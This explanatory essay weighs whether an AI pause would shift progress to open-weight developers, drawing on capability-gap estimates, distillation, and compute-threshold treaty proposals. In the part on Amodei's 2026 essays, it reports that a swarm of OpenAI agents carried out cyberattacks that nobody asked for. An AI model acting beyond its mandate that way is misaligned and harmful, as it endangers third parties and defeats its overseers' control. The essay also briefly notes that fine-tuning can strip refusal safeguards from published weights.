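# Would a pause at frontier AI labs just shift progress to open-source developers?

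## The objection and the pauses it was raised against

The best-known proposal to pause advanced AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. A pause in this sense is a voluntary or legally required halt to training above some level of capability or computing power. It mainly affects the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

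Critics objected within days that others would carry on, so a pause would move progress elsewhere instead of stopping it. Those others might be rival states, or they might be people who build AI in the open, such as university groups, hobbyists, and companies that publish their models for anyone to download. The objection was raised again in 2026, when the frontier labs' own employees and chief executives proposed slowing down.

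In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a fairly narrow six-month pause. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. Other AI research would continue, with more of it going into making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect products already on the market. It suggested that a limit on computing power could determine what the pause covered. In response to worries about rivals, it said six months was too short for them to catch up.

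### Weights, training and compute

A language model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn input text into output. To set the weights in training, the developer's computers work through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predict each next one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model does not change the weights.

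Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the total for a training run its training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer from the same model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run uses as much arithmetic as thirty billion such answers, so a university group that could not train the model may still be able to run a copy.

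Developers decide whether outsiders can get a copy of a model. Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People often loosely call these models "open source", although the training data usually stay private. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can add a skill or remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

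Open-source developers have very unequal resources. Hobbyists and most academics start from weights that somebody else paid to train. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek train models with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch and publish them. Such firms can raise large sums. Z.ai and MiniMax, also Chinese open-model developers, raised $560 million and $620 million respectively when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Egypt Independent. An argument about what "open source" will do during a pause can therefore hold for one of these groups but not the others.

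### The objection in 2023

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* carried a short version of the objection from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He wrote on Twitter that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium and stop all teams" from scaling up language models, unless governments stepped in. His claim of impossibility therefore applies to a voluntary pause. The institute had asked for government action as its fallback, which Ng also opposed because he thought it anti-competitive, a terrible precedent and bad innovation policy. He later called the whole proposal "ill-advised" in his newsletter letter *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*.

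Greg Benson, chief scientist at the software company SnapLogic and a professor at the University of San Francisco, called a pause "virtually impossible" in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* He said the technology had become so accessible that individuals could build and run their own language models, and he asked how anyone would enforce a pause. But building a model costs far more than running one. In 2023 a private person could run and fine-tune a small model, which the institute's proposal allowed, but could not train a rival to GPT-4 at home.

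Some critics welcomed the prospect of others carrying on. *The AI 'Pause' Proposal Is Deceptive and Alarmingly Hazardous* (Vessenes, 2023), an opinion piece of 12 April for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, predicted that independent labs and foreign rivals would not pause, and urged open developers to race ahead. Peter Vessenes, a technology investor who co-founded the Bitcoin Foundation, saw the letter as a power grab by a few rich men. As an alternative, he wanted to build on the model of EleutherAI, a research group that had published its own language models for years, at 100 to 1,000 times its scale worldwide. He did not explain how he arrived at that multiple, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups of EleutherAI's size were about to take over from OpenAI.

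The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, estimated that at most four places could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the following six months. He thought training was the best stage to limit AI because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, expertise and good data. A commenter on his post replied that unrestricted research might give any party outside the US government's control, especially China, an insurmountable advantage.

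Nora Belrose took the objection further that September in *AI pause will likely backfire*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that met its advocates' goals, and argued that even if someone could, enforcing it worldwide would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. A pause that covers every developer avoids the objection that progress will move to those left out, but it needs far more enforcement. How much more depends on how many developers could do frontier training, and Mowshowitz's count of four suggests that the number was small in 2023.

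### Three claims that the objection runs together

"Open source will carry on" can mean at least three things:

- **Continuation:** smaller-scale AI work goes on during the pause.
- **Overtaking:** open developers reach the level at which the frontier labs stopped, and then pass it.
- **Spread:** published weights put dangerous abilities into many hands, whoever trained them.

The 2023 proposal allowed continuation by design. The institute was worried about systems beyond GPT-4, and a thousand academic projects below that level would not have produced one. An open developer could support the pause without giving up its ordinary work, and at least one did. Fortune (2023) listed among the signatories Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which had helped create the openly published image generator Stable Diffusion. Benson's point about individuals is largely that continuation would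 occur, which by itself does not weaken the case for a pause.

Overtaking would do real damage, and it comes in degrees. Suppose that a pause holds the frontier labs at capability level H, that without it they would have reached level F by some later date, and that by then the best developer outside the pause has reached level O. The displaced share, meaning the part of the prevented progress that outsiders make instead, is then

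displaced share = (O − H) / (F − H),

or zero if O is below H. With invented numbers, let the labs stop at 100 when they would have reached 112. If open developers get to 103, the displaced share is a quarter. If they climb from 90 to 98, they have made a good deal of progress and the displaced share is still zero. For a pause to "just shift" progress, the share would have to be close to one.

Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a feared Chinese lead in AI would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. The same questions apply to open-source developers who overtake paused labs. A short pause may also leave little progress to shift to them. Mowshowitz expected the six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, since the labs could keep collecting data and improving their techniques during it.

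The size of the displaced share depends on the capability gap, meaning how many months the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one, and on what open developers can do once nobody is ahead of them. They can now cheaply acquire part of a stronger model's ability by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. A pause would stop the labs from supplying stronger models to copy. Algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability, could continue outside the labs, though perhaps more slowly without their contributions.

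Open developers don't have to overtake the frontier labs to spread dangerous models. If the frontier has become dangerous, a model well behind it can still be dangerous to publish. Mowshowitz saw this in 2023. He had relatively little hope of controlling what people would build on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta model whose weights were already in circulation. A training pause does nothing about weights that are already public, and the closest the institute's letter came to addressing this was its call for systems to track model leaks. But open developers can publish weights whether or not the frontier labs pause, and without a pause they would have stronger models to distil. The spread of published models is therefore mainly a reason to want other measures in addition to a training pause. It is a reason against a pause only if the pause also weakens the defence against those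 models.

### The objection in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures that day, and there were 1,224 by the time Zvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research in case they are needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They accepted much of the old objection as a premise, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI named the open-source community among those it hoped to work with.

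The economist Christian Catalini still asked, as The Next Web reported, why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The 2026 version of the objection concerns Chinese companies, whereas Benson's concerned individuals. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) noted that Chinese models performed almost as well as Western ones and were also available as open weights. It cited a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. That figure compares countries and doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, because Chinese companies can keep their best weights private too.

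Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had once made the objection himself. In January 2026, he considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would go on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). By September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each lab, then limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. He distinguished this pacing from a halt to training. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the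 models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

Amodei wants to limit what others can build if they do not slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. If the controls hold, the American labs can slow down somewhat and keep their lead. This addresses the risk that Chinese companies, open or closed, will overtake them, but does little about the spread of models already published, which need no new training run.

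In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that carefully built systems will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If so, a long halt at the frontier labs could make published weights more dangerous. The argument is weaker against a slowdown, because the labs would keep building and could use their existing models for defence.

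Chinese officials rejected the September essay within two days. The Foreign Ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The government does see dangers in AI. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) described an essay from the same weekend in which the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime.

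In December, senior Chinese advisers rejected calls to slow frontier research at a forum in Hong Kong. *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen as saying that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller account, which shows more room for agreement. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which is close to what worries Amodei. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not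 know in advance when a model would overstep its limits.

None of these men runs a company that publishes weights, and Moonshot or DeepSeek might act differently under pressure from their own government. Still, the statements are good evidence that Chinese developers would not join a voluntary slowdown on American terms, but much weaker evidence that those developers could take over the frontier. In September, Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, urged Chinese labs to speed up. Huawei makes AI chips and so profits from faster building, but the reason Xu gave was that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*), which suggests that he believes they are still some way behind.

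## How far open-weight developers would get if frontier labs stopped

Estimates of the capability gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026 range from under two months to ten months. The best-documented estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

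The index uses item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and in the simplest version the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together allows comparisons between models evaluated on different tests.

Epoch used a lenient rule for deciding when open-weight models had caught up. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it refitted the index on many resampled sets of results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher increases the gap from four months to six.

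The choice of tests can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests, the model performed similarly to GPT-5, then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months where the questions were private and by 4 to 6 months where they were public. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do so more than other developers. Part of the difference may also come from how the models are run, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies,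 some of which serve the models badly.

Two respectable indices give very different estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the US frontier. The model came out on 16 July and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index.

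The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached an open model's score on another Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in between. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Epoch's average includes the time between releases, whereas a release-day figure measures the lag when it is smallest.

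The gap also differs by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber ability (finding and exploiting software flaws). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3 did not match them immediately; the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap on Epoch's cyber index at six to seven months by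 October.

Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag on public tests of general ability, but it is probably too low for real work, where six to eight months has better support. Neither estimate counts models that frontier labs have built but not released.

### Is six months too short to catch up?

The Future of Life Institute told its critics in 2023 that rivals could not catch up within six months. It was right about open developers, whose models were still well short of GPT-4 eight months after its release. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch AI's scale. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released that July, scores 113, and Yi-34B, released by the Chinese company 01.AI in November, scores 117.

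The same reply would be much weaker now. If open developers are four months behind and keep up their pace, they would catch up with the paused labs four months into a six-month pause and move ahead of them in the remaining two. If they are eight months behind, the pause would end before they caught up.

The usual estimates of the gap between open and closed models give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. During a pause, the relevant gap is the time open developers would need to reach the best model that exists when the labs stop, which is longer if the frontier has just jumped. scaling01 estimated this gap for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and which scored about 5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. The estimate was 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months on the trend of all leading Chinese models.

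Moonshot seems to have been a little quicker. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and by then the model had passed Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. Fable 5 is within about a point of Mythos Preview according to scaling01, which uses a different index, so this comparison is rough. An earlier case took about as long. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 matched it that December, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*.

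In both cases, though, the frontier labs kept releasing better models while the open developers were catching up. A steady lag of four months means that open developers have progressed as fast as the frontier labs, but it doesn't show whether they could have done so without the labs' work to build on.

### What open developers take from the frontier

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers whether such companies could make up for a tenfold disadvantage by finding better methods themselves, copying the frontier labs' methods, or distilling the labs' models. Each approach would narrow the gap only if it helped developers with less compute more than it helped those with more.

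Only the first of these could take an open developer past the frontier. Scarcity pushes researchers to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several efficient techniques. But research also needs compute, and AI labs spend most of their compute budget on experiments rather than the final training run. Some inventions also bring larger gains at larger scale. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch concludes that if either side finds new methods faster, it is probably the richer one.

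Copying an AI model is faster than inventing one, and even academics can do it. A small university team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, when the public knew only the broad outline of its design. The team's version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. But AlphaFold 2 needed only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly seven thousand times as much, which is far beyond a university group's budget. Richer developers can copy large models, and several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Even if they understood a new model immediately, though, they would need perhaps three months to train their own, and frontier labs that hadn't paused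 would advance further in that time.

Distillation is the method that Epoch thinks helps poorer developers most. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, with these results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
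| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. Distillation can therefore save a developer a great deal of compute on one narrow skill, but broad ability is harder to transfer. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to train R1's distilled models, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

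How much Chinese developers owe to distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is in dispute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation played at most a small part in Kimi K3. He credits skilled execution, and cites Moonshot's report that changes to the design, data and training made K3 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

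The two claims are compatible, because Anthropic's is about what the companies took and Lambert's is about how much it helped one of them. Outsiders can't properly check either claim, since none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined came with its full data recipe. Lambert's claim is an informed judgement based on the quality of the model and a visit to Moonshot's team, not a measurement.

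Lambert also gives a reason to expect a slowdown that doesn't depend on distillation. He thinks Chinese labs get more out of their capital partly because they concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than inventing the next paradigm. If frontier labs stopped, this cheaper work would run out once open developers caught up. Until then, they could keep copying published ideas and training on the paused labs' existing models, so they might approach the frontier at close to their old speed and slow down after passing it.

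*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, the paper estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. On that estimate, a Chinese lab that had caught up with the frontier and had nobody to follow would advance at a little over half the frontier's previous pace. Research speed here rises roughly with the square root of compute, so with Epoch's tenfold gap the lab would advance at about a third of that pace.

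Parrack uses his estimate to defend the kind of pacing Amodei proposed, such as a cap on the compute labs spend on research. He estimates that an American lab could match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security. Its lead would hold steady, and hardly any progress would shift. A complete halt would not allow the lab to keep pace this way. Parrack's argument also depends on chip export controls and on better protection against theft of the labs' weights and methods.

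### Would researchers, money and chips move?

A long pause might also send researchers to open developers. Those who wanted to train larger models could leave the paused labs and take unpublished methods with them, and some researchers already move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Higher pay at frontier labs discourages such moves. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A lab that stopped training could still sell its existing models and keep paying its staff, though perhaps not through a pause of several years.

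Investors would have a reason to fund open-weight developers once an open model equalled the best closed one. Chinese labs have so far raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones, as Interconnects points out, so even a modest shift in investment could matter to them. The supply of chips is harder to predict. Chinese developers already rent some chips through cloud companies and obtain smuggled ones. If the frontier labs stopped training, they might use their chips to serve more customers, or cloud companies might lease the spare capacity to developers who were still training.

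American companies that publish weights would be the first candidates to use that capacity. Amazon, for example, has its own data centres and money, and plenty of customers. Whether a company like that stays outside a pause may matter more than anything hobbyists do. Companies also change their minds about openness. Meta championed open weights in 2024 but later prepared a closed model. Nobody has measured how staff, investment or chip rentals respond to a halt in frontier training, because no halt has lasted long enough.

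### How much progress would shift: an illustration

The displaced share can be worked out from three quantities. Let g be the gap in months, T the length of the pause in months, and r the open developers' pace during the pause relative to their pace before it. Suppose that without the pause both sides would have gone on advancing at the same constant speed. The labs would then have made T months of progress. The open developers start g months behind the frozen frontier and advance by rT months, so

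displaced share = max(0, rT − g) / T.

The values below are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Length of pause | g = 4, r = 1 | g = 4, r = 0.5 | g = 8, r = 1 | g = 8, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 67% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| 24 months | 83% | 33% | 67% | 17% |

In a six-month pause, open developers overtake the labs only if the starting gap is short and they hardly slow down. As the pause lengthens, the gap matters less and the share approaches r. Progress "just shifts" to open developers only if the pause is long and they do about as well as they did when the labs were still advancing.

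A constant r is too simple. If open developers keep their full speed for the four months it takes to draw level and then fall to half speed, a 24-month pause shifts to them 10 of the 24 months of progress the frontier labs would have made, or 42%. The share would be higher if talent and chips moved to open developers. It would be lower if the frontier labs would otherwise have sped up, for instance by using their own models for research, because they would then have made more progress in the T months of the pause than at their old pace.

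### The interruptions of 2026

Three interruptions at frontier labs in 2026 superficially resemble small trials of a pause. The earliest, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, interrupted access. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US government was still debating how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be released when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out and drew praise for matching an earlier Anthropic model at agent tasks. An interruption of access can show whether customers switch to open models when a closed one becomes unavailable. It can also narrow the measured gap between open and closed models without any open developer speeding up. scaling01 thinks a similar effect explains much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, because the American labs were holding back stronger models.

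The other two, both at OpenAI, did stop some training. The company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on 18 August, and it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Parrack estimates that these pauses, together with failed training runs and a cancelled release, cost OpenAI weeks to months. The pauses show that a leading lab can stop at short notice and start again.

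We can learn very little from OpenAI's halts about the open developers' pace. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, before the longer-planned work at OpenAI had stopped for the second time. Anthropic and Google were not pausing, so Moonshot and DeepSeek still had new models to follow. And if a large training run takes about three months, no open developer could have planned one in response to an eleven-day halt and finished it before OpenAI resumed.

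## Compute thresholds that bind every developer

A pause could apply to every training run above a certain size, whichever company conducts it. The Future of Life Institute suggested this in 2023 because most researchers considered total computation a good proxy for a model's power. In principle, such a rule would bind Moonshot or Amazon as much as OpenAI, and exempt academics and hobbyists whose runs are far smaller. The institute gave no figure, but it wanted to stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

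A limit on training compute at GPT-4's level would have failed within two years. DeepSeek-V3, which in December 2024 matched GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about a seventh of GPT-4's total, so DeepSeek could have trained it legally. Whether a threshold stops open developers from overtaking the labs therefore depends on how low governments set it and how often they lower it.

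### How the rule would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, with compute limits for every developer. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect would be capped separately at 10²³ FLOP.

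An inspector can estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed reached in practice, and the running time. The treaty's unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format. At half that speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The same cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

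Governments would first have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

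A developer planning a run between the two limits would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a Chinese open-weight company or an American university would need the other country's approval. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical staff could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a halt if its abilities looked worrying. To catch undeclared runs, they could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat declared computations to see whether the results matched.

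### A high limit or a low one

The best-known thresholds in American law are a hundred times higher. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for its reporting rules. Neither banned any training, but 10²⁶ FLOP is an obvious threshold for a pause meant to affect only the largest developers.

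The choice greatly changes who is affected. The table scales up the treaty's figures, including a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, on the assumption that larger clusters are equally efficient.

| Limit | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 or 2 | about $40,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | about $4 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | about $400 million |

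Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. All three are above the treaty's limit but at most a twentieth of 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an unusually large open-weight model from 2024, took only about 4 × 10²⁵. These models are old by now, but a successor trained with ten times as much compute as R1 would still be well under 10²⁶.

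A ban at 10²⁶ could therefore let capable open-weight companies carry on much as before while the frontier labs gave up their largest runs, which is close to what the objection describes. But the frontier labs could also keep training below the limit, and they have more researchers and more chips for experiments than the open developers. There is no obvious reason why open developers would make most of the progress below the limit.

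A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop DeepSeek from training another V3, but it would also affect much smaller organisations, such as start-ups and well-funded universities, which can afford 130 chips, especially if they rent them. A training run on a single server with eight H100s would cross the lower limit, above which runs need approval, in about two weeks. Most hobbyists would be unaffected, since very few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

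The lower limit is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need a cluster large enough that intelligence services could probably locate it. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would require a cluster not much larger than those that are hardest to find.

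Some methods open developers use to catch up would fall below even the low limit. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek did when it distilled R1, takes 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount that requires approval. Training the same model on 100 billion tokens, the amount MiniMax may have gathered from Claude, would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That run would need approval, but the treaty would not ban it. Distillation would still help open developers approach the paused labs' capabilities more than exceed them.

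The cap on further training of existing models closes a more serious gap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Without the cap, an open developer could take the best published model and use another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it.

### Algorithmic progress

As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute permits more and more capable models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is a, the requirement falls a hundredfold in

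t = ln 100 / ln a

years, which is 4.2 years for a = 3 and 1.1 years for a = 60. By then, a developer could train a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today with 10²² FLOP, on 16 chips in about a week, without asking anyone's permission.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 supports at least the lower estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, performed better, and needed about a seventh of the compute, a reduction of roughly threefold a year.

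The treaty's limit is lower than the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 partly to leave room for such gains. But it is only three times lower, a margin that would last a year at the slower rate and about three months at the faster one. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. If progress has continued at these rates, the same amount of compute in December 2026 can achieve what would have taken about 5 times as much in mid-2025 on the low estimate, and 300 times as much on the high one. A government that adopted the treaty now would need a new limit and would be very unsure what it should be. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there.

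Progress might well be slower during a pause than in the years the estimates cover, when the frontier labs were working at full speed with ever more compute. Under a worldwide limit, nobody could test ideas in larger runs, though the labs could continue experiments below the limit.

Academics would contribute too. They rarely train large models, but they publish methods that others use at scale. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training models on human preferences, which many open developers adopted. Universities' share of algorithmic progress is hard to measure because frontier labs keep many of their methods secret.

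Algorithmic progress also sometimes comes in jumps rather than at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone reduced compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size during a pause would use up the treaty's margin at once, and regulators might have little warning.

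A limit on training compute also doesn't count the compute that reasoning models use to answer, and more of it often improves their answers. Very heavy use would still need a large cluster, which the treaty would place under inspection. But inspectors would then have to judge what a model was being used for, which is harder than checking whether someone was training a new one.

### Restricting research

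Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must restrict research as well as compute. The treaty would control or prohibit work on better AI chips and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading training over many small sites, because such training could take place outside the monitored facilities. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

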